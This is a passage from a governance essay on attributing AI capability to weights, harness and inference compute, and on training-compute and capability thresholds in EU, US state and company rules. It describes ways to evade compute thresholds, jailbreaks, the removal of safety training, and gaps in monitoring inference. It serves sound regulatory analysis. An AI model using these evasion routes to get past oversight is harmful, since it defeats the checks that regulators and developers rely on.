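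Agents can also train other models, which gives the harness another way to affect weights. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had the same DeepSeek model train a small Qwen model while working in three different harnesses. The trained model improved by 4.3 points on average with Codex, 2.6 with Claude Code and 0.2 with CheetahClaw. With one run each, the order is uncertain. Someone testing the finished Qwen model would credit any such difference to its weights.

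### When better technology brings investment

Growth accounting has the same problem. Better technology makes new machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them, and the accounts credit the extra output to capital. The economist Charles Hulten discusses this in *Total Factor Productivity* (2001).

Suppose technology improves by 2% a year and capital has a weight of one third. If firms invest a constant share of output, capital per worker eventually grows as fast as output per worker. If that rate is g, then g = 2 + g/3, so g is 3% a year. Growth accounting attributes 2 points to technology and 1 to capital. But if technology stopped improving, growth in output per worker would eventually fall to zero, so in that sense technology is responsible for all 3 points. Yet if firms had kept capital per worker constant, output per worker would have grown by only 2% a year.

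Better weights can similarly bring investment in the harness and inference compute. A model that can reason productively for an hour gives users a reason to pay for an hour of reasoning, and a model that writes good code makes a harness cheaper to build. An analysis that holds h and c fixed misses these responses. If the analysis instead lets h and c change and then divides the gain among w, h and c, it credits part of the new model's influence to the harness and the compute budget.

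### What can still be measured

A tester can always measure the effect of a specified change to a specified starting system without dividing credit. In Huang and colleagues' results, replacing Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with GLM-5.2 in the original harness added 24.1 points. Replacing it and also letting GLM-5.2 rewrite the harness within the time limit added 34.5 points. The description of the change therefore has to include which other inputs may be adjusted in response, and how much time and compute is allowed for adjusting them.

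A measured effect doesn't necessarily carry over to another starting system. If Qwen already has its GLM-written harness, switching to GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.2's own harness adds 19.2 points instead of 24.1. Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The equivalent for AI systems is a table of v(w, h, c) that lists each score with the weights, harness and budget that produced it. Readers can look up the change relevant to their decision, and an empty cell means that nobody has tested that combination.

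## Training-compute thresholds and proposals to regulate more than the model

Filling in a table of v(w, h, c) takes thousands of runs, and testers can't begin until the model exists. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York wanted a rule that developers could apply earlier, so they set thresholds for training compute, a single number that measures only what went into the weights.

### What current rules count

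The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of models that pose "systemic risk". Providers (the companies that put the models on the market) must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute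 used to generate all 100. It should also count the compute used to produce any existing weights it builds on.

Providers can leave out tests, failed experiments and reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning). They can also leave out the training of a large model whose outputs a smaller one learns from, even though the smaller model may gain a great deal from that training. Distillation can therefore add little to the smaller model's compute total. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 100 billion tokens of examples for a smaller one, generating them takes 2 × 10²² FLOP at two FLOP per parameter per token, or 0.2% of the threshold.

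Other companies often modify a model after its release. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model poses systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. The fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed usually used less than 1% of the original training compute.

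Read literally, the one-third rule can also leave a large model without a responsible provider. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the second added only 22% of the original compute, which is less than one third.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, writes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that only developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework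 for managing catastrophic risks.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March, which will make New York's rule nearly the same as California's from January 1, 2027. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. As in California, a $500 million revenue test determines which developers have the heavier duties.

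The RAISE Act also contains a small attribution problem. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", but the Act's definitions don't specify a test for this. If the test were to remove the model entirely, almost any such harm would disappear, so almost every contribution would look material. It would be more informative to put a model from below the threshold into the same harness, with the same budget, and see whether it could do the same damage.

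The US federal government has moved away from compute thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability in cyber operations. The order contains no compute figure. Developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the order disclaims any mandatory licence.

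| Rule | What brings a model under it | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute, or designation by the Commission | The model's provider, including anyone whose modification takes over a third of the original compute |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
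| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| US executive order, June 2026 | A classified benchmark of cyber ability | Developers who volunteer |

The federal approach uses a capability threshold, so it doesn't need training compute to estimate what a model can do. But whoever runs the benchmark must still choose a harness and token budget for each model, and outsiders can't check whether those resemble what an attacker would use.

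### A company that only builds a harness

Suppose a company licenses a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and builds a harness that doubles the model's success at finding software flaws. The harness doesn't change the weights or add to the training compute. Customers could run the system a thousand times longer without adding to it. The company has trained nothing, so it isn't a frontier developer under California or New York law, however large its revenue. In Europe, it has used none of the compute that would make it the provider of a modified model.

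A rule that counts training compute can miss large gains in capability. The harness that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for DeepSeek-V4-Flash added 16.6 points without changing the model's training compute.

The harness builder may have other duties under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, which can apply to the finished product. The European Commission also describes one case in which a company that trained nothing becomes a model's provider. This happens when the original developer has clearly ruled out the EU market and the company sells a product there that contains the model. The exception depends on where the original developer offers the model, not on how much the harness adds to the model's abilities.

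### The case against thresholds

Ord set out the main argument in February 2025, in the essay on inference scaling that Forethought published. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A compute threshold works only if the models it leaves out are less dangerous than the models it covers.
2. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, and extra inference compute lets it do more.
3. The thresholds don't count inference compute.
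4. Enough inference compute can lift a model from below the threshold to the level of models above it.
5. So the threshold leaves out some systems that are as dangerous as those it covers.

Forethought gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when its inference compute is increased by four orders of magnitude. The user would need to pay for the extra compute only on a few important tasks.

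*The Inference Gap* (2026) calls this problem threshold decoupling and points out that developers could exploit it by keeping training runs small and selling heavy inference. It adds that tests at a fixed inference budget become outdated when users have access to more compute, and that hidden reasoning makes a system harder to audit.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises four other ways to stay under a training-compute threshold, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. The European count includes the compute used for the first three and the compute used to produce any reused weights, but it excludes all inference for users.

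It is clear from their texts that the thresholds don't count inference compute, and there is very strong evidence that inference compute raises performance. The dispute is over whether it can raise performance far enough.

Models below a fixed training-compute threshold can also become as dangerous as those once above it, even without more inference compute. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year. If so, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to produce one year would take about 10²⁵ the next. A fixed threshold would therefore go out of date even if every improvement came from better weights.

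The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission confirms that this level moves as the best models improve. A small model that matches last year's best models by using extra inference compute might therefore fall outside the definition, even though it could do everything that worried regulators about those models. The definition is good at identifying the most advanced models, but it doesn't test whether a system is dangerous, since a pathogen recipe is just as dangerous after a better model comes out.

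### How much inference compute would it take?

Earlier estimates suggest that one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one order of training compute. Let C be the training compute of the smaller model, T that of the model it has to match, and r the number of orders of inference compute per order of training compute. The smaller model's inference compute then has to grow by a factor of

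m = (T/C)^r

The table gives this factor for r = 1 and r = 2.

| Smaller model's training compute | To match 10²⁵ FLOP | To match 10²⁶ FLOP | To match 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 to 4 | 20 to 400 | 200 to 40,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 to 100 | 100 to 10,000 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 |

A developer can easily evade a training-compute threshold by training a model just below it and using more inference compute. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs only two to four times as much inference compute to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Any cut-off has this weakness, and even without the extra inference compute, a model just below the threshold is nearly as capable as one just above it.

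Forethought's example involves a much larger jump, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take between a thousand and a million times the inference compute. The essay's rule of thumb, that each order of magnitude of inference compute replaces 0.7 orders of training compute, gives about 19,000 times. Ruiloba Portilla's data, after the corrections described earlier, would give 130 to 4,000 times if the exchange rate held over the whole range, but those data cover only the step from about 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

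Cost alone would not stop someone who wants a few valuable answers from using far more inference compute. If an ordinary job uses 10,000 tokens and costs 10 cents, using a thousand times as many tokens would cost $100, and a million times as many would cost $100,000. A government could easily pay $100,000 for an important result, but a company with a million customers a day could not pay that for each of them.

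The bigger obstacle is that returns usually flatten first. A thousandfold increase takes the 10,000-token job to 10 million tokens, where recent models were still improving on hard mathematics. A millionfold increase takes it to 10 billion, a hundred times the largest budget in AISI's cyber-range tests. Models levelled off within 16,000 tokens on medical conversations, so even a twofold increase would have been mostly wasted there.

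Ruiloba Portilla found that scores flattened as token budgets grew in every half-year period, and that models with more training compute did better at any given token budget. Both findings count against a leap of three orders of magnitude. But on a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP matched the next group up by using about ten times as many tokens. The budget at which scores peaked also grew over time on most benchmarks, so the plateau may not keep a threshold effective indefinitely.

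Goemans and colleagues give examples of smaller jumps that have already happened. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that repeatedly combined its own attempts performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Extra inference can therefore probably make up for about one order of magnitude of training compute, at least on tasks where answers are easy to check. The evidence that it can make up for three orders is weak. The larger model stays ahead if its user also buys more inference, but the smaller one could still become capable enough to cause a disaster.

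A harness adds to the problem, and nobody has a general way to convert its effect into training compute. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5. A gain of 5 would make a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on the tasks tested, though perhaps not on others.

### Training compute as a first filter

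Defenders of thresholds argue that the number only has to pick out the models worth testing, not correctly identify the dangerous ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". For that purpose, it needs to be easy to apply, available early and roughly accurate.

Developers can estimate training compute before there is a model to test. For many language models, it is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a developer planning a model with 100 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens can expect to use 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the AI Act, the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the Act's compute threshold, which can be before training starts. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%.

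Training runs above the thresholds also cost many millions of dollars, so the filter leaves out universities, individual researchers and most small companies. A requirement to test every new model for dangerous capabilities would apply to them too.

Under the European rules, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can present evidence that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough to exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

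This is a strong defence of having a threshold, but it leaves a gap in the evidence, because the threshold determines which models get tested and therefore which ones regulators learn about. The Commission can designate a small model that has become dangerous in a new harness only if somebody notices, and the provider had no duty to check. Testing a sample of models below the threshold would help, as would monitoring the public leaderboards where new harnesses appear.

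The claim that authorities can verify training compute also needs qualification. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and US rules have relied on figures that developers report themselves. In cooperative data centres, software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who try to disguise their work. Chips that count their own operations would be harder to fool, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

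A regulator could lower the threshold to leave a margin for gains from inference. Under the 0.7 rule, a hundredfold increase in inference compute is worth 1.4 orders of magnitude of training compute. To catch every model that could use this increase to match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would have to be 10^(26 − 1.4), or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed a still lower limit, an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, though its aim is to halt the development of superintelligence. Ruiloba Portilla, whose study was part of a fellowship with that team, concludes that thresholds remain workable if they allow for gains from inference.

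Lower thresholds cover more harmless models. Ansari's paper on hardware cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because leading training runs have grown so quickly. Whoever updates the threshold has to decide whether to raise it as the largest training runs grow or lower it as better algorithms make equally dangerous models possible with less compute.

Forethought considers lowering the threshold only for models whose training lets them make good use of long reasoning. This would exempt many older or simpler models from the lower threshold, but regulators would have to define "good use", and the rule would lose much of its clarity.

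Counting inference compute directly is harder still. A limit on a model's total inference would mostly measure its popularity. If 100 million people each use 1,000 tokens, they use 100 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as an attacker who uses a billion on a single target. A limit on inference per task would track the danger more closely, but it would depend on what each user does after the model is released. Forethought describes this as a shift from regulating dangerous objects, as training-compute thresholds do, to regulating dangerous uses.

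### Non-model gains

In their June 2026 paper, Goemans and colleagues call improvements "non-model gains" if they come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training. The term covers gains from inference compute, harnesses and private assets, and others they expect to matter later, such as robot bodies, learning during use, and the combined effects of many interacting AI systems.

Developers currently do most of their safety work before releasing a model. This approach fails if they can't bring out abilities that users later find, if they can't control the dangerous abilities they do find, or if each missed ability does more harm than before. The paper focuses on the difficulty of finding abilities before release. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate harness around Claude Code for a hacking campaign, a use that developers would want to discover before release.

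One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a harness or more compute can achieve. Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Like most impressive examples, it used a model at or near the frontier. On this view, regulators should keep focusing on the best models.

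Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models become more capable, even if the best results still require the best model. They want the new rules to supplement model-level rules, not replace them.

AISI's tests support both sides. With the same token limit, Kimi K3 usually completed much less of a simulated attack than the leading US models did, so the weights still mattered a great deal. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which may be enough for someone who can try repeatedly.

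Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Google has an interest in sharing responsibility with the companies that build on its models. But it also sells cloud services, so some of the proposals would burden Google too.

### Rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud services

Rules for systems would apply to companies that build products on other people's models. If a coding assistant or general-purpose agent is far more capable than its underlying model, its maker would test the product for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, as model developers do now. The main objection is that there are too many such companies and their products are too varied. Goemans and colleagues answer that most products, such as language-learning apps and customer-service agents, don't extend what AI can do, so existing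 law is probably enough for them. They accept that the exceptions will be hard to find.

The comparisons of finished harnesses suggest that the exceptions may be few. METR, for example, found no significant difference between Claude Code and a very simple loop. But the gain from a harness depends on the model inside it, so a regulator would have to repeat the comparison whenever the maker switched models. Rules for sellers also wouldn't cover people who write a harness for their own use.

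Rules for companies would cover their structure and procedures, such as safety committees, channels for reporting problems and reviews before deployment. Stricter versions would require registration or permission to operate. According to Goemans and colleagues, attention began to shift from models to organisations with *Entity-based regulation in frontier AI governance*, a 2025 report by Ball and Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment. This approach has an advantage when credit for capability is hard to divide, because a company could be required to review any large increase, whether it came from new weights, a new harness or longer reasoning.

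Critics worry that companies will meet such duties only on paper, and that licences protect established companies from competition. Rules for companies also do little about open-weight models, which outsiders can change and run. Goemans and colleagues largely agree, so they present these rules as a foundation for more specific measures.

California and New York already regulate more than the model to some extent. The RAISE Act requires large developers to manage risks from their internal use of models, not just from models they release. But both states use the revenue test in addition to the compute test, so neither law covers a company that earns $2 billion a year from harnesses but has never trained a frontier model. Dropping the compute test would cover that company, but also every large bank and supermarket, so a law based on companies would need another sign of serious AI work, such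 as spending on AI development.

Rules for AI agents would limit what agents may access and do, give each one an identifier, and standardise how they communicate. These rules are meant to address failures that arise when many agents interact, such as collusion or poor coordination, which can't be found by testing one model. Regulators don't yet know enough about these failures, and Goemans and colleagues call first for better tests of groups of agents. An identifier also helps only if the person running the agent leaves it on.

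The paper answers the objection that its proposals are premature by saying that it doesn't expect every measure to work immediately. It argues that governments should prepare alternatives now, because they will have nothing ready if they wait until model-level rules have clearly failed. That is a good reason to fund research, but a much weaker reason to impose duties before anyone knows whether they help.

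Rules for cloud services would use the companies that rent out computing power as a checkpoint. These companies could verify customers' identities, automatically scan some activity for signs of misuse such as pathogen development, or look for unusual patterns of inference compute. Privacy law, customer contracts and cost are obstacles, especially when customers run their own models on rented hardware. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining weak signals. For example, a sudden rise in compute together with a warning from an automatic content check might justify looking at selected records, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for the work. They concede that nobody has yet studied in depth whether this is feasible.

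Compute patterns alone seem unlikely to reveal cyberattacks. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens for a simulated attack is not much more than Lewis's improved harness used on 169 ordinary bug reports, so a cloud provider that looked only at volume could hardly tell the two apart. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 for AISI's hardest range, which would not stand out on a software company's bill either.

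### Measures that apply when a model runs

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) examines in more detail what authorities or cloud companies could do when a model is used. It sorts twenty measures into monitoring (finding out how people use a model), verification (checking claims, such as which model a company is running) and enforcement (restricting or stopping use). It rates each measure's readiness from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

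Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially, but the rating covers only the basic technology. For example, a provider may already keep detailed usage records for billing, but a regulator would also need to know that the records are complete and that nobody has tampered with them.

Ansari therefore also considers who might try to defeat each measure: the developer, the company running the model, the user, or someone who fine-tunes the model or builds a harness for it, each with low, medium or high capability. The measures are adequate against users of low or medium capability when the company running the model cooperates, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside the model, though controls on the platform around it may survive.

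The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based on documents from four vendors. A second person rated seven of the measures, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. The ratings apply only when a commercial provider runs the model, so they don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

Inference is harder to supervise than training, for example through identity checks. A large training run belongs to one customer who uses thousands of chips for weeks. Inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software, and a customer can split a big job among several accounts. Inference also doesn't need one enormous data centre, and Forethought notes that this would make it harder for governments to keep track of AI by watching the largest sites.

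### The most credited input and the easiest to control

A law that restricted whichever input contributes most to capability could be hard to enforce. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with three similar models, that input was the harness, which accounted for 88% of the variation. A harness is also the hardest input to withhold, because it is software that anyone can copy and that GPT-5.6 Sol can write for about $500.

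Ansari's paper on hardware gives three reasons why governments find training compute attractive as a basis for regulation: large training runs need power and buildings that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. None of these reasons depends on how much of a system's performance comes from training.

| Input | What a regulator can observe | What a regulator can restrict | What gets past |
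|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large data centres, chip sales, developers' estimates | Advanced chips, very large runs | Better algorithms, distillation, false reports |
| Weights | Public releases and commercial access | Access to closed models | Copies of open-weight models |
| Harness | Commercial products and published code | Very little | Copied or private harnesses |
| Inference compute | Cloud accounts and token use | Cloud access, advanced chips | Split jobs, privately owned hardware |

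The value of regulating an input depends on how much capability a dangerous system would lose without it and how likely the regulator is to keep it from people who would misuse it. Suppose an attacker's system would lose 30 points if its harness were replaced with the best freely available one, and 20 points if its weights were replaced in the same way. If a regulator has a 5% chance of withholding the harness and an 80% chance of withholding the weights, the expected loss is 1.5 points for the harness and 16 for the weights, even though losing the harness would lower performance more.

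These invented figures would change if the developer published the weights. The regulator would have no chance of withholding them and would have to rely on controlling chips and cloud access, where Ansari's measures are weakest against the most capable adversaries.

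## Testing a model against a danger threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. It applies however the system got that ability, so it avoids the gaps in rules based on training compute. But applying it requires measuring the ability, and the result depends on the harness and inference compute used in the test.

### Why a threshold needs a ceiling

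In the invented example used earlier to explain Shapley values, a team had new weights, a new harness and a larger inference budget. Suppose a score of 50 or more means that a system could help someone cause serious harm. The verdict on the new weights then depends on what else the team upgrades for the test:

| Test conditions for the new weights | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness, old budget | 30 | Below the line |
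| Old harness, larger budget | 45 | Below the line |
| New harness, old budget | 60 | Above the line |
| New harness, larger budget | 85 | Above the line |

The Shapley values were 42 points for the weights, 21 for the harness and 12 for compute. All three are below 50, but the full system scores 85. The Shapley values are averages that include cases in which the new weights run in the old harness, but an attacker who can get the new harness has no reason to use the old one.

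A danger test should instead estimate the highest score that a particular actor could reach. If H is the set of harnesses the actor could obtain and C is the most inference compute the actor could afford, then

ceiling = max v(w, h, c), over every h in H and every c up to C

If the actor can also fine-tune the model, the maximum has to cover fine-tuned versions too. In the example, an actor limited to the old harness can reach at most 45, while one with the new harness reaches 60 even on the old budget. The same model is below the threshold for the first actor and above it for the second, so a verdict means little without specifying which actor it applies to.

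Apart from chance, a model's ceiling is at least as high as any score it gets with a permitted harness and budget. One clear success can therefore be enough to show that the model has crossed a threshold, but a failure shows only that this harness and budget weren't enough.

Chance can also push the estimate too high. If ten harnesses all have a true score of 45 and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the highest measured score will be about 49.6 on average. Testers should therefore run the winning harness again and use the new score.

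Some thresholds depend on how much a model adds to what people could already do, so testing against them requires a baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one threshold at whether a model gives novices meaningfully more help in making biological or chemical weapons than the tools available in 2021 did. For new types of these weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

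Comparing each new model with a baseline from a fixed date helps testers notice danger that builds up in small steps. If each new model added 5 points and testers compared it only with the previous one, scores could rise from 10 to 50 over eight releases without any single increase looking important.

### What company frameworks require of a test

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. One way to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is for "a tool-augmented model" to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Because the definition specifies tools, it includes part of a harness.

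Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance from a model. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model (its account of who might cause harm, and how) could get from the model being tested. It asks testers to use the highest-capability settings, the best available harnesses and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and to try fine-tuning too if it plans to release the weights. This comes close to the ceiling defined above, although OpenAI doesn't specify a token budget or how many harnesses to try.

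The version without refusals matters because refusals can hide an ability without removing it. If a model scores 20 only because it refuses most of the tasks, the score could jump once someone finds a jailbreak, a way around the refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of compute. They conclude that an evaluation of published weights doesn't apply to the versions other people make from them.

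That conclusion is strongest for tests of a model that still refuses harmful requests. Testing a model that doesn't refuse accounts for the removal of safety training, but it can still miss skills that someone adds by fine-tuning the model or building a better harness.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, effective July 2026, describes the actor more specifically than the test. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

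Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also limits inference compute indirectly. One way the company's models could cross it is by being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If a researcher costs $100 an hour, a model would have to do an hour of that researcher's work for $500 or less.

However, the policy sets no general standard for the harness or token budget in a test. Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

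| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The adversary in each threat model | Described in the weapons thresholds, from people with basic training to teams with millions of dollars |
| Harness | The best available at the time | No general standard |
| Inference compute | Highest-capability settings, but no token budget | No general standard, but a cost limit for automated research |
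| Later improvements | Results are a lower bound, and OpenAI reassesses as needed | A new report on risks every three to six months |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds to trigger stronger security and deployment controls, as Toh and Jain note.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for using 1% of compute on elicitation. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods could become outdated. The new requirement is closer to the right goal, but outsiders will find it much harder to check than a percentage.

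Anthropic also found that it hadn't always followed its earlier rules. In a review from the same month, still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps.

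OpenAI has also sold a high-compute setting without testing it separately. GPT-5's "pro" version, released in 2025, ran an existing GPT-5 model with parallel inference compute. In its system card (its published account of a model's safety tests), OpenAI treated the ordinary version's results as strong proxies for the pro version's. Relying on these proxies is reasonable when a model is far below a threshold, but not when it is close. In the invented example, the larger budget adds 15 points in the old harness, which would raise a model's score from 40 to 55.

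### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models as High in cybersecurity. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which it had not yet released.

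After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access". This describes the most the model can do, and it might not meet the threshold in an ordinary setup.

A test can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it, which is why Astra's score on a public benchmark would have been poor grounds for the decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI was concerned that these flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

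Experts then tried Astra on real software. It found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a well-protected operating system, it found several flaws that together gave an ordinary user full control.

These demonstrations are better evidence than a benchmark average, because the threshold concerns what a system can do at its best. They still left room for judgement, because the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI doesn't define "many".

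OpenAI uses preset scores as warning signs, but its leaders make the final decision after an internal safety group reviews all the evidence. Real thresholds are therefore less clear-cut than the line at 50 in the invented example.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

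Most customers can't reproduce OpenAI's published results on the newer flaws, because those results come from the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, not from the default product. Testing the default product would instead have measured how well OpenAI's safeguards limit what the model can do.

OpenAI's rules may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical level.

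### How large a safety margin?

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound because harnesses and methods keep improving. A developer can allow for this by requiring safeguards before the measured score reaches the danger line. With the line at 50 and a margin of 10, any model that scores at least 40 would need them. In the invented example, this rule would require safeguards after the test that gave 45 but not after the one that gave 30, even though the same weights score 60 with a better harness.

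A developer could base the margin on past gains. For each earlier model, it would compare its own best score before release with the best score anyone got from the same weights over the next year. Suppose the gains for five models were 3, 5, 6, 11 and 20 points. A margin of 6 would have been enough for three of the five, and a margin of 20 for all of them.

Even a margin of 20 might not be enough for the next model. If its gain is equally likely to have any rank among the six models' gains, there is a one in six chance that it will be the largest. A margin of 20 would also require safeguards for every model that scores at least 30, including many that would never become dangerous.

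Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin in scaling so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. That margin is small compared with some known gains. At Ord's exchange rates between inference and pre-training compute, a user could exhaust it by using 6 to 43 times as much inference compute. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold.

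Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that its evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions. It then replaced the fixed factor with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model without extra safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The policy didn't define that distance with a number, so careful people could disagree about whether a model qualified.

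OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, also calls for "appropriate safety margins" without specifying how large they should be.

Goemans and colleagues think that gains from inference compute are easier to forecast than those from harnesses. Token budgets can be ordered by size, so a tester can measure a model's score at a few budgets and extend the curve. Suppose a model scores 30 with 1 million tokens, 36 with 10 million and 42 with 100 million. If the trend continues, it will score 48 with 1 billion and 54 with 10 billion, so it would be above the danger threshold for an actor who can use 10 billion tokens.

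This forecast is too high if the curve flattens, which is the safer mistake, and too low if the tester has measured only the slow start of an S-curve.

Harnesses have no such order, so researchers can't place next year's best harness on an axis and read off its score. It may depend on an idea nobody has had yet. Researchers can measure what past improvements added, but those gains also depend on the model. Goemans and colleagues expect basic tools to add less as models improve, while complex systems with many steps and tools may add more. The average gain across past models could therefore overestimate how much simple harnesses will help future models and underestimate the gain from elaborate ones.

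Differences between models complicate forecasts for inference compute too. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, noze lists these results:

| | First attempt | Within four attempts | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 93% |

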